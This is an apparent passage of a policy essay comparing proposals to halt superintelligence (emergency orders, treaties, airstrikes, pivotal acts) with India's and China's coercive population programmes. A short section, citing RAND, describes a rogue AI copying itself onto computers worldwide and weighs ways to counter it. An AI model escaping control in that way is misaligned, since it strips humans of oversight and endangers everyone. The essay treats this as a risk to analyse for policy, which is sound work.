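On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a non-military "Super Intelligence Force". It is a four-member team led by Jay Clayton, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026). ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports that its stated purpose is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World" in AI. The team coordinates the government's dealings with technology companies, operators of critical infrastructure and others.

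The Force soon gave the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has not passed a law requiring such audits, so much of the pressure to meet the deadline probably comes from what companies think the government might do if they miss it. Outside audits are a good idea, but a company that agrees out of fear this year may have no duty to continue under the next president.

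Congress has also considered planning for superintelligence. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days, and that the options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence included nationalization. MIRI took this as a sign that the senators were serious. The bill would have officials study nationalization but would not let them seize a company.

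None of these measures would help much once an AI had copied itself onto computers around the world. Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) considers three responses: detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing a specialized AI to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer finds none of them dependable. The first two could also cripple hospitals, food supplies and the communications governments would need to organize a response, and the third would require trusting another powerful AI.

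This is a good reason to plan early, and to put more effort into keeping control than into regaining it. Planning could be worthwhile even if every last resort is bad, because officials who had studied the options would be less likely to cause a disaster by choosing one in a panic.

### Which of these powers are extraordinary?

Several of these powers are new to AI but fairly ordinary elsewhere. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug", and the MONITOR Act would do something similar. Governments also recall dangerous products, ground aircraft and refuse building permits. An emergency shutdown order could fit this tradition if a law defined the emergency and a court could review the order soon after.

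The June order is harder to classify. Keeping a dangerous technology from foreigners is a normal use of export controls, but the order also took a product away from American customers without any published test. Another article in Just Security describes the administration's approach to regulation as broad executive discretion that avoids normal rulemaking and, as far as possible, the courts. That approach may not last, because the Supreme Court generally expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency takes on a power of great economic importance.

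The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would have legislative authorization, but they are unusual because few laws restrict how fast a company's research may advance, though many forbid unsafe products. Companies might challenge some restrictions as violations of free speech, since the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, though probably not a model's weights. Nationalizing the industry would be a greater step, and shutting down the global internet would affect billions of people who had no part in building AI.

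Congress could write the rules for emergency halts in advance. The Center for American Progress wants it to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict AI models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Under such rules, the government could still have withdrawn Fable and Mythos in June, but it would have had to explain its decision publicly and defend it in court if Anthropic objected.

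## Coercive population control from the 1960s to the 1980s

Predictions of mass death led to demands for extraordinary powers long before anyone tried to build superintelligence. In 1968 two American biologists argued that people were having more children than the Earth could support and that governments might have to stop them. Over the next fifteen years, India and China ran two of the largest coercive birth control programs in history. India had been trying to limit its population since 1951, and both governments had their own reasons for the programs, so the timing does not show that the predictions caused them.

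### What Ehrlich predicted and proposed

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford University biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The world had well over three billion people, and he estimated that the number would double in about 37 years. He wrote that food production in poor countries was falling further behind population growth every year. He argued that better harvests could save many lives for a while, but only population control could prevent the deaths that would follow.

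Ehrlich wanted the United States to control its own population first, through rewards and penalties if possible but "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". The penalties he described were mostly taxes. The government would tax parents as if they earned $600 more for each of their first two children and $1,200 more for each later one. A couple with ten children and an income of $25,000 would therefore pay tax on $35,800. The government would also tax cribs and diapers, with exemptions for the poor, and give couples prizes for every five years of childless marriage. Ehrlich thought the chance that Americans would do any of this was perhaps one in a thousand.

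In a Retro Report documentary, the writer Stewart Brand says, as people often do, that Ehrlich also recommended putting sterilizing drugs in the water supply. This slightly exaggerates Ehrlich's position. Ehrlich described it as a plan that others often mentioned, and said that no suitable drug existed and that society would probably dissolve before the government could use one. But he blamed the lack of a drug on "criminal inadequacy" in research, and he wanted a new federal department to fund work that might produce one.

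Ehrlich's proposals for poor countries were harsher. He favored a form of "triage", an idea he took from William and Paul Paddock's book *Famine—1975!*. The United States would stop sending food to countries it considered beyond help, which the Paddocks thought probably included India, and would make food aid to other countries depend on population control. After an Indian minister suggested sterilizing every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have used what he called "coercion in a good cause" by pressing India to go ahead and sending helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors.

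In a later edition of the book, Ehrlich hoped to control the size of the American population through changes in people's values instead of rewards and penalties, but he kept the sentence about compulsion.

### Hardin's "mutual coercion"

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Garrett Hardin (1968) gave a more general argument for restricting births. He imagined herders who share a pasture. Suppose there are ten of them, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $300 of damage to the grazing, a loss that all ten share equally. The owner's share of the loss is only $30, so he adds the cow, although the group is $200 worse off. The other nine reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

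Hardin thought having children worked like this in a welfare state, because other people pay part of the cost. He didn't expect appeals to conscience to help, since the people who ignored them would have the most children. His remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", by which he meant coercion that a majority of the people affected consent to. Taxes, parking fines and laws against bank robbery are coercive, and most people support them because they also bind everyone else.

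The essay does not set out a law on births or explain whose majority would count. Hardin's model also fits less well in a poor village without a welfare state, where parents bear most of the cost of their own children and may need them as workers and as support in old age. It would be hard to persuade such parents to agree to coercion, and neither India nor China let them vote on it.

### India's program before the Emergency

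India began the world's first national program to limit population in 1951. The historian Matthew Connelly distinguishes family planning, which helps people have the number of children they want, from population control, which aims at a population size for the whole society. India called its program family planning, but many of its supporters wanted population control. In *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, the historian Gyan Prakash draws on Connelly's work and traces support for population control back well before independence. In 1940 a planning committee under Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, warned that birth control among the upper castes was leading to the "gradual predominance of inferior social strata".

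Foreign organizations provided money and advice. The Ford Foundation made its first large grant to the program in 1959 and placed consultants inside the health ministry. The World Bank commissioned a study, published in 1958, that modeled how high birth rates would slow India's economic growth. According to *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022), the study strongly influenced Indian policymakers.

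In 1966 the government began paying for sterilizations and intrauterine device (IUD) insertions, as both institutions had recommended. India needed American grain at the time, and President Lyndon Johnson raised population growth in talks with Prime Minister Indira Gandhi about food aid. No record of those talks survives, but Prakash concludes that the Americans used the aid as leverage.

The payments worked best on people who were hungry. The state of Bihar had met only 12% of its target for IUDs. During the famine of 1966–67, 100,000 people came forward for an IUD or sterilization, and 200,000 did so the next year, mostly for sterilization, which paid more. The historian Marika Vicziany therefore argues that the program was coercive long before the Emergency. Ravi Gulhati (1977), in *India's Population Policy*, a World Bank staff paper, instead calls coercion a "brief flirtation" that ended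 in 1977. Vicziany seems closer to the truth, because a man who accepts an operation to feed his children has only a little more choice than one who will lose his job if he refuses.

The government still did not make sterilization compulsory. Sripati Chandrasekhar, who took charge of family planning in 1967, wanted to sterilize fathers of large families, but the cabinet turned him down. Officials relied on payments, targets and mobile surgical camps, which helped raise male sterilizations from 1.3 million in 1970–71 to 3.1 million in 1972–73. Then the 1973 oil crisis squeezed the budget and sterilizations fell.

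### The Emergency

On June 25, 1975, soon after a court found Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, her government declared a state of emergency. The police arrested 676 politicians that night. Over the next 21 months, by Amnesty International's estimate, the government jailed 140,000 people without trial. It also censored the press and ruled by decree.

A new population policy followed in April 1976. Gulhati explains that it ruled out nationwide compulsory sterilization "at least for the time being", and only because India had too few doctors and administrators to carry it out. Any state that felt ready could go ahead. Maharashtra's legislature passed a compulsory sterilization bill in August, but India's president never signed it, and other states waited to see what would happen.

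Even without such a law, officials could withhold housing, loans and medical benefits from government employees who had two children and refused sterilization. The government also controlled ration cards, licenses and permits, so it could pressure people who did not work for it. Citizens who objected were unlikely to get help from the courts.

Those who agreed could receive 150 rupees if they had no more than two children, 100 if they had three and 70 if they had four or more. These were large sums for a poor family. The central government also rewarded the states by tying 8% of its aid to their results.

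Much of the pressure came from the prime minister's son Sanjay Gandhi, who held no government post but toured the country urging chief ministers to sterilize more people. According to The New York Sun's *Birth Control*, a review of Connelly's *Fatal Misconception*, he also began a slum clearance campaign in Delhi that bulldozed entire neighborhoods. The chief ministers competed to raise their targets and passed the pressure down. Public servants often had weekly quotas of people to bring in for sterilization, and those who fell short could lose their pay or jobs. In some states the quotas applied to teachers, tax collectors and police officers.

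The government that took office in 1977 appointed the Shah Commission, under a retired chief justice, to investigate abuses during the Emergency. India's Ministry of Home Affairs (2025), in *Data on Sterilization*, gave parliament the commission's figures. They show 2.6 million sterilizations in the year to March 1976, slightly above the target, and 8.1 million in the following year, almost double the target. The two years total 10.8 million, though the first began almost three months before the Emergency.

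| April 1976 to March 1977 | Target | Sterilizations | Share of target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Maharashtra | 562,000 | 833,000 | 148% |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |

The commission also received 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people, and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization, or about one for every 6,000 operations. The true number of deaths could easily be higher, because some families probably never reported one.

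Nobody knows how many of the operations were forced. A member of parliament had asked the ministry to separate voluntary sterilizations from coerced ones, but its answer did not. Gulhati thinks that if the figures are real, only widespread pressure could explain so large a jump in one year. He had reason to doubt the figures, because officials under pressure to meet quotas had falsified records before. In one district in 1966, records listed 14% of the men who had vasectomies as over 50, but an on-the-spot check found that 49% were.

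Most of the people sterilized were men, because a vasectomy is quicker and safer than the operation for women. The poor were especially likely to be sterilized. Pelras and Renk cite intelligence reports that officials also singled out Muslims and members of scheduled tribes, which are indigenous groups with a special legal status. The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025) describes villages where small children usually ran around naked until parents became so afraid of forced sterilization that they dressed even toddlers.

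### Song Jian and the one-child policy

China had already cut its birth rate sharply when it adopted the one-child policy. Chinese women had an average of nearly six children in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, after a campaign for later marriages, longer gaps between births and smaller families. Deng Xiaoping, who became leader in the late 1970s, wanted incomes to rise quickly, and slower population growth would leave fewer people to share the country's output.

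The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has done the most to explain why the government chose such a strict limit. Her account centers on Song Jian, a missile scientist who had trained in the Soviet Union and specialized in the mathematics of control systems. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) recounts that Song's mentor, Qian Xuesen, had been Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. Song therefore had access to computers and powerful people while China's social scientists were still recovering from the Cultural Revolution.

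A population projection starts with the number of people of each age. It applies assumed birth and death rates to estimate the next year's numbers, and repeats the calculation for each later year. Song's team projected that if women continued to have three children each, China would have more than four billion people by 2080. If they had only one, the population would peak soon after 2000 and then shrink. Song thought the ideal population was around 700 million.

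His figure of four billion is easy to check roughly. A population stays level if women have about 2.1 children each, so with three children each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the one before. After four generations, a billion people become

1 billion × (3 ÷ 2.1)^4 ≈ 4.2 billion.

The arithmetic was correct, but it depended on a birth rate that had halved in a decade staying the same for a century. Song's equations also treated the number of births as something the government could adjust, as an engineer adjusts a missile's course, and left out what officials would have to do to women pregnant with a second child.

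Marketplace (2010) reports that Greenhalgh says Song "wowed" audiences at important meetings with his computer projections. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argues that Song persuaded China's leaders that a one-child limit for almost everyone was "the only way out". Her evidence for Song's influence is good, but he may have influenced the policy's severity more than its basic idea. In 1979, before his projections reached the newspapers, some local governments were already rewarding couples who stopped at one child.

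### How officials enforced the one-child limit

In September 1980 China's Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child. Couples who promised to stop at one could get cash, better housing or help with schooling. Those who had another could lose their jobs or owe fines larger than a year's income. As in India, local officials had targets to meet, and their careers depended on the results.

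The officials kept records of women's pregnancies and contraception. They made many mothers have an IUD fitted after their first child and pressured couples with two children to accept sterilization. They also forced some women to have abortions, sometimes late in pregnancy. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors performed about 21 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions by the government's own count. Most of the people sterilized were women.

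Enforcement varied by place and year, and many rural families had a second or third child anyway. Some paid the fine, while others hid the child from officials. An unregistered child could have trouble getting schooling or medical care, and so bore part of the punishment for the parents' violation.

### How far the forecasts caused the coercion

India's program was seventeen years older than Ehrlich's book, so the book can't have started it. An Indian minister had also proposed compulsory sterilization before Ehrlich endorsed the idea. Fears about the size of India's population were much older still. Origins' *Population Bomb Debate over Indian Population* quotes a British viceroy who in 1888 blamed the threat of famine on people "yearly multiplying" beyond what the soil could support.

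A forecast about poverty mattered most to Indian planners. Williams's *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), based on the Shah Commission's archive, argues that the government saw sterilization as a technical way to reduce poverty, and that economists had long treated population control as a condition for development. Warnings of hunger still had some influence. In 1959 the Indian government had predicted a serious food shortage for 1965–66. When drought came in those years, India had to rely on American grain, which gave Johnson his leverage.

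The forecasts don't explain the timing of India's sterilizations. Since the 1950s, planners had expected rapid population growth to hold India back, yet sterilizations fell after 1973 and tripled in 1976–77. The most important change in between was that Indira Gandhi jailed her opponents and censored the press. The forecasts don't explain the differences between states either, since Delhi carried out almost five times its target while Kerala fell short.

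Quotas explain some sterilizations that the famine forecasts do not. An official who was one short of his quota had a reason to sterilize an old man whose wife could no longer have children, even though this would do nothing to prevent famine. According to Pelras and Renk, many of the people sterilized were ineligible under the program's own rules, which excluded anyone over 55, anyone unmarried and anyone with fewer than two children.

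Still, the alarm about population growth mattered, because without it an authoritarian government would probably have jailed its opponents and left people's fertility alone. Decades of warnings had made population control seem urgent and respectable, and had led to the offices, camps and targets that Sanjay Gandhi then used. Asoka Mehta, a planning minister in the 1960s whom the Emergency government later jailed, had called population growth "the enemy at the gate" and accepted that "some will get hurt".

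In China the link between forecast and policy is more direct, because Song presented his projections to the people who made the decision. Greenhalgh (2003), in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, traces the policy's main ideas to Western science and rejects the common American view that it was simply a product of communist repression. The specific source is disputed. Ridley, a science writer, writes that Song heard about *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome that predicted collapse from growing population and shrinking resources, over a beer with a Dutch mathematician at a 1978 conference in Helsinki. *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* replies that Song's name isn't in the conference proceedings, and that the work he is known to have cited is *Blueprint for Survival*, a British environmental manifesto with no connection to the Club of Rome.

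This matters more for the Club of Rome's reputation than for the question of cause. *Blueprint for Survival* also warned of disaster from overpopulation, so Western alarm reached Song either way. Song added a specific limit on the number of children and the prestige of missile science. The Communist Party could already enforce such a limit because it had officials in every village and faced no elections.

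### How the programs stopped

India's campaign ended because Indira Gandhi called an election. She announced it in January 1977, apparently expecting to win, and relaxed the Emergency. Once people could speak more freely, their anger about sterilization became obvious, and the government withdrew many of the measures before the vote. In March her party lost to a coalition led by the Janata Party. Pelras and Renk find that voters were more likely to reject the ruling party in the states where coercion had been worst.

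The new government renounced compulsion and renamed the program "family welfare", but it kept many parts of the 1976 policy, including the larger payments. The central government continued to set targets until 1996. Parliament created special courts in 1979 to try people for abuses during the Emergency, but the government fell two months later. Gandhi returned to power in January 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that the special courts were unlawful, and no trials took place.

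Some of the damage lasted. Pelras and Renk compare children born after the campaign with their older siblings. They estimate that in a state that performed twice as many sterilizations as the central government had considered achievable, the younger children were 34% less likely to receive the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. The most likely reason is that parents no longer trusted public health workers. The program also shifted from men to women. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* cites a 2015–16 survey in which female sterilization accounted for 36% and male sterilization for 0.3%.

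China's policy lasted much longer. After the 1983 campaign, which angered many villagers, the government allowed more exceptions. In much of the countryside, couples whose first child was a girl could have a second, but most people in cities were still limited to one child. Chinese demographers warned for years that the population was aging and the workforce would shrink. The government let all couples have two children from January 2016. In 2021, with births still falling, it raised the limit to three and abolished the fines.

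## Legitimacy and consent in the two cases compared

The population programs and the proposals to stop superintelligence rest on the same basic argument, that something people do freely endangers everyone else, so someone may stop them. Most of the AI proposals would take far less from people than India and China took. But several would give the people affected even less say than Indians had in 1977, when they at least voted the government out.

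| Measure | Who decides | Whom it binds | What people lose | Can they refuse or appeal? | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India's sterilization drive | A government ruling by decree | Mostly poor parents | Fertility, and sometimes their lives | Refusal could cost a job, and courts rarely helped | Seldom |
| China's one-child limit | The Communist Party | Most couples | Fertility, pregnancies and income | Some paid a fine or hid a child | The fines, but not the operations |
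| Sabotage and airstrikes | One government or a coalition | Any country with a forbidden or feared project | Chips, buildings and possibly lives | A government can close the site, but its neighbors have no say | Not the deaths |
| MIRI's November treaty | The United States and China | Chip owners and AI researchers, plus countries that stay out | Chips, some research and some privacy | Governments can raise disputes, but researchers can't | Mostly |
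| Bostrom's global surveillance | A world authority or one superpower | Everyone | Nearly all privacy | No | Only if the authority gives up its power |
| Pivotal act | One AI project | Everyone | At least the freedom to build AI | No | Perhaps not |
| American halts | Officials, under laws passed by Congress | Developers and their customers | Access to a model, and revenue | Sometimes in court, and later at elections | Yes |

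### What people would lose

The best reason not to equate a cap on computing power with the population programs is that the programs' harms were harder to reverse. A man whom Indian officials sterilized in 1976 could seldom get his fertility back, and nothing could undo a forced abortion. Under a cap, a government can pay a company for its chips, and a researcher who has to leave AI can find other work. The scale also differs, since India sterilized 8.1 million people in a single year, while MIRI hopes to monitor thousands or tens of thousands of specialists.

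The burdens would also fall on different people. Indian officials put the most pressure on the poor, who had few ways to resist, while limits on AI would first affect some of the world's richest companies. OpenAI's president could pay for political opposition to regulation, which no villager in Haryana could have done. A graduate student whose research topic became illegal would be in a much weaker position than OpenAI, but a better one than the villager.

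A halt would still cause harm that nobody could reverse. If better AI would have found a cure for a disease, some patients would die waiting for it, and the treaty's exemptions for medical AI would probably not prevent all of those deaths.

Airstrikes and pivotal acts could easily do more harm than the population programs. India's campaign led to 1,774 reported deaths, while a strike that led to nuclear war could kill many millions. Describing "the AI proposals" as milder without saying which ones is therefore misleading.

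### Applying Hardin's test

Hardin defended coercion that a majority had consented to and that applied equally to everyone. India's campaign met neither condition, because the government had jailed its opponents and the campaign's quotas fell mainly on the poor.

A halt under a published American law would come closest to meeting a test of legitimacy and consent. Elected legislators whom voters could replace would write the law, and it would bind every developer in the country. The June 2026 order against Anthropic meets the test less well. It relied on an export-control law that Congress had passed, but Congress had never agreed on a rule for withdrawing AI models. The order also applied to only one company, and the foreigners who lost access had no vote in the matter.

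Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would accept the same limits on training as everyone else, although each could block a ruling against itself. If an American president submitted the agreement as a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, but Chinese citizens would have no comparable say. Even if everyone in both countries supported the treaty, that would be only about a fifth of the world's population.

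Hardin's test requires the agreement of a majority, not of everyone. If governments representing most of the world's people supported a ban, one country's refusal would not by itself make airstrikes to enforce it illegitimate. Critics object that a country that never joined the ban has not agreed to obey it, but bank robbers don't agree to the laws against robbery either. The analogy is weaker when it comes to shared institutions. A bank robber lives under the same legislature and courts as the people who punish him, while a country outside the ban shares only the United Nations with the coalition, and the UN Charter generally forbids the attack.

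Neither rival consents to being sabotaged, though each is exposed to the other. The people watched by Bostrom's surveillance system could in principle consent to it, since it would cover nearly everyone and a majority might vote for it. However, he also allows for one superpower imposing it on the rest. A project planning a pivotal act could not ask anyone's permission, because it would have to keep its plan secret to prevent others from interfering.

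A policy that passed Hardin's test could still be wrong, because the test shows whether a majority accepts a burden, and some burdens are too severe for a majority to impose. If 60% of Indians had voted to sterilize every father of three, the operations would still have been wrong. Wearing a camera for life may well be too severe in this sense, but losing the right to own 17 unmonitored AI chips probably is not.

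### Weaker states under the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues expect almost every country to follow the United States and China into the treaty, if necessary after being offered benefits or threatened with economic sanctions. The two leading countries could add members to the council, and could also invite other governments to join its discussions without a vote.

A country like Brazil would have to choose between accepting American and Chinese inspectors and losing access to AI chips. The September draft on the If Anyone Builds It website goes further by requiring members to get permission before selling other advanced chips to non-members. It defines these as chips made with 28-nanometer technology or newer, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The treaty's agency might approve most of these sales, but a government that depended on that approval would find it hard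 to refuse membership.

This pressure somewhat resembles India's treatment of public employees, who could lose their housing if they refused sterilization. A country that signs the treaty to keep its supply of phones and laptops has consented only in a weak sense. The comparison is limited because the treaty would involve a government accepting inspectors rather than a person accepting surgery. Members also have some right to decide who can buy their products.

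Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to its joining the AI treaty as a country. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear inspections, in which Taiwan follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's principles without belonging to it. That arrangement has worked well for reactors, but under the AI treaty Taiwan would have to obey rules it could not vote on, while China could veto changes to them.

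The treaty's dispute procedure is also for governments. Under the September draft, a member that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the country that complained, the council takes over. The council votes by majority in that draft, so eight smaller countries could outvote all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The vetoes in the November version prevent this.

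The unequal arrangement has a good defense. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while nearly everyone else gave them up, and 191 countries belong to it. MIRI's draft is fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would have to give up superintelligence too. Smaller countries have almost no influence over the present race, which endangers their people as much as anyone else's, so many of them might reasonably prefer a treaty run by two governments to a race run by a few companies.

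But a halt doesn't logically require two vetoes, as the September draft shows. The best argument for the vetoes is that the United States and China would probably refuse to join without them. This gives other countries a practical reason to tolerate the vetoes and a fair claim to something in return, such as seats on the council after a fixed number of years.

### The risk that developers already impose

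Yudkowsky thinks who should regulate a product depends on whom it endangers. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that if a product endangers only customers who understand the danger, governments should usually leave it alone. If it can kill bystanders, as cigarette smoke can, cities and countries can set their own rules. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, it should be governed by treaties.

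Supporters of a halt can answer complaints about coercion by arguing that AI developers are already coercing everyone else. Nobody asked people in Brazil or India whether they accept a chance of extinction so that an American company can build superintelligence. Some developers admit that the chance is considerable. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's past estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". A company would not get permission to build a chemical plant that it expected to have a 10% chance of killing a city's population, however useful the chemicals were.

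Hardin and other supporters of population control made much the same argument about large families. Anyone who rejects that argument for births but accepts it for AI needs to explain how the two cases differ.

The two cases differ in how much harm a single decision can do. India had more than 600 million people in 1976, so no couple could cause a famine by having another child, and sterilizing one man did almost nothing to prevent one. A government that wanted a noticeable effect had to coerce millions of people. If MIRI is right, one superintelligence project could kill everyone, so stopping a few projects could prevent the disaster.

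The interests at stake also differ. Whether to have a child is one of the most important decisions people make, and few governments can be trusted to make it for them. A company's interest in training a larger model is mostly commercial, although its researchers also care about knowledge and its customers may benefit a great deal. These differences are a strong reason to think that limits on AI need less justification than limits on births.

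Still, a lack of consent does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. Drivers impose a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had a veto. Superintelligence is objectionable because of the size of the risk, so people who think the risk is tiny can consistently let developers continue.

Even if developers have no right to impose a risk, that also doesn't settle who may stop them. If a man stores explosives in his house, his neighbors may call the police, but they may not burn the house down. Similarly, the recklessness of AI companies doesn't give one of them the authority to disable all the others.

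Some remedies also impose risks on people who haven't consented. An airstrike on North Korea, for example, would endanger people in Seoul. A defender of the strike can answer that the risk of war is smaller than the risk of extinction. That may be true, but the defender is then comparing two risks that nobody accepted, and can no longer condemn developers simply for acting without consent.

### What Americans say they want

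In the newest polls, most Americans say AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64% said it was "too fast" (the figure mentioned earlier), 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Among Democrats 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error is wider for each party than for the whole sample, so the Republican majority is less certain.

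About eight in ten respondents thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and just under half said the same about competing with China. But only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Many people seem to want the government to control AI without trusting the politicians who would do it. They might prefer published rules and independent courts to broad emergency powers.

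CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on September 18, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that Americans want to slow development, "not stop it". This is less encouraging for supporters of a ban and suggests that the public is closer to Amodei's position than to MIRI's.

AP-NORC's summary mentions no question about banning superintelligence, inspecting data centers or using force. Someone who answers "too fast" might want stricter testing, fewer data centers nearby or a worldwide halt. A useful question about force would name the target country and mention the risk of retaliation, since people may support "enforcing a ban" without imagining a war with China. Even overwhelming support among Americans would not show that the people living near the target consented.

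### The case for deciding democratically

The best-known criticism of these proposals on democratic grounds came from within the field that studies human extinction. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at a similar center in Cambridge. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that the field's dominant approach rests on moral views that few people share, such as the view that humanity ought to reach the most advanced technology possible and fill the universe with happy beings. Someone who believes this may accept extreme measures for a very small reduction in risk, because so many future lives depend on it.

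The critics are probably right that these views are unusual. But people can oppose extinction without holding them, because extinction would kill everyone alive today, and Yudkowsky's case for a ban relies mainly on those deaths. The criticism applies better to arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous future populations.

Their warning about emergency powers is more important. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a crisis to strengthen their own authority and avoid oversight. People accept more government power when they are more afraid, and they fear nothing more than extinction. They note that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack and to keep far more military information secret. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers, even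 after accounting for the severity of the disaster. That finding is suggestive, but countries with strong emergency powers may differ in other ways that also increase deaths.

Another example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The National Security Agency later relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which few people had expected in 2001. Congress ended that program in 2015, so a democracy can take back such a power, but it took fourteen years and a leak by Edward Snowden. The Act had passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1, which suggests that democratic approval is poor protection when frightened legislators have little time to think.

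India's program spread from health workers to teachers and the police. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, predicts that the powers needed to enforce an AI moratorium would spread in a similar way. Inspectors would start with data centers, then check ordinary processors and electricity use, and finally ban other technologies that seemed dangerous. This exaggerates MIRI's proposal, since the treaty exempts small groups of chips and restricts only AI. But better algorithms would create pressure to keep lowering the limit on unmonitored chips.

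Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize mass surveillance and preemptive force, but they don't oppose every drastic limit on technology. They complain that researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly, and cite a 1976 convention against altering the weather or environment as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research. They note that Bostrom argued two decades earlier that a country's decision to develop a technology capable of causing extinction could count as aggression and could justify violating its sovereignty. They are less fair when they call extreme surveillance his "preferred solution", since he gave no overall verdict on it.

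Their alternative is for ordinary people with varied views to deliberate and then vote on which risks to take. They defend this on practical as well as moral grounds. In mathematical models by Lu Hong and Scott Page, a diverse group of problem solvers can do better than a group of the most able individuals. But those models assume that everyone can recognize a better answer when someone finds it. Nobody can yet do that for the safety of superintelligence, so diversity might help people reject bad plans without helping them identify one that will work.

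Supporters of a quick halt can answer that deliberation takes time and that the companies won't wait for it. This is a serious problem, but a legislature might solve it democratically by ordering a short halt first and using the time to consult the public about a longer one. The demand for democratic decisions also counts against the companies, since no electorate has voted to build superintelligence.

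### Could extinction be a "supreme emergency"?

Some moral rules might no longer apply if everyone's survival were at stake. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a government may deliberately kill innocent people only in what he called a supreme emergency, a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. In such an emergency, the danger is imminent and horrifying, and the government has no other way to prevent it.

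Walzer's example is Britain's bombing of German cities. After France fell in 1940, Britain had few allies and hardly any other means of hurting Germany, and a Nazi victory would have been an unparalleled disaster. He thought these facts might justify bombing civilians for a time, but not the raids of 1944 and 1945, when Britain had powerful allies and other ways to win. Most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after this justification had ended.

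India's campaign would easily fail this test. Its planners feared harm that would develop over decades, and they could have continued with voluntary family planning. Extinction is at least as horrifying as anything Walzer had in mind, so the AI case depends on whether the danger is imminent and whether other remedies exist. Governments haven't yet tried a treaty. An attack now that knowingly killed many civilians would be very hard to justify on Walzer's terms.

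Most of the AI proposals don't need such an extreme justification, because capping training or recalling a model kills nobody directly. Calling them emergency measures may even weaken the case for them, since it encourages people to compare them with bombing cities, when drug approval would be a more accurate comparison.

Supporters of force have a strong reply, because Britain could see the German army across the Channel, whereas a superintelligence might give no warning until it was too late. But a government that doesn't wait for an imminent threat could kill people because of a theory about what might happen in ten years. Many frightening theories turn out to be false, and requiring a threat to be imminent gives governments time to find out which ones.

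The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects to the exemption itself. Walzer allows it to states defending their political communities, and Coady asks why a stateless group fighting for its survival couldn't claim it too. If such a group could, some terrorism would be permissible. He would rather treat the ban on killing innocent people as having no exceptions in practice. His worry applies strongly to AI, because a company planning a pivotal act, or a lone attacker with a firebomb, could also claim to be saving humanity.

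An emergency should also end. Walzer thought that nuclear deterrence had made supreme emergency permanent, since governments were always threatening to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war. He reluctantly accepted the threat for the time being, but insisted that governments keep looking for a way out. If a halt lasted for decades and its members were always ready to enforce it with airstrikes, they would have the same obligation.

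## The evidence behind the two alarms compared

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over technology, compared Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich in the week that TIME published Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes. Its article *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) argues that both men forecast mass death with far too much confidence and won over clever people by sounding scientific. It predicts Yudkowsky will turn out to be "just as wrong as Ehrlich".

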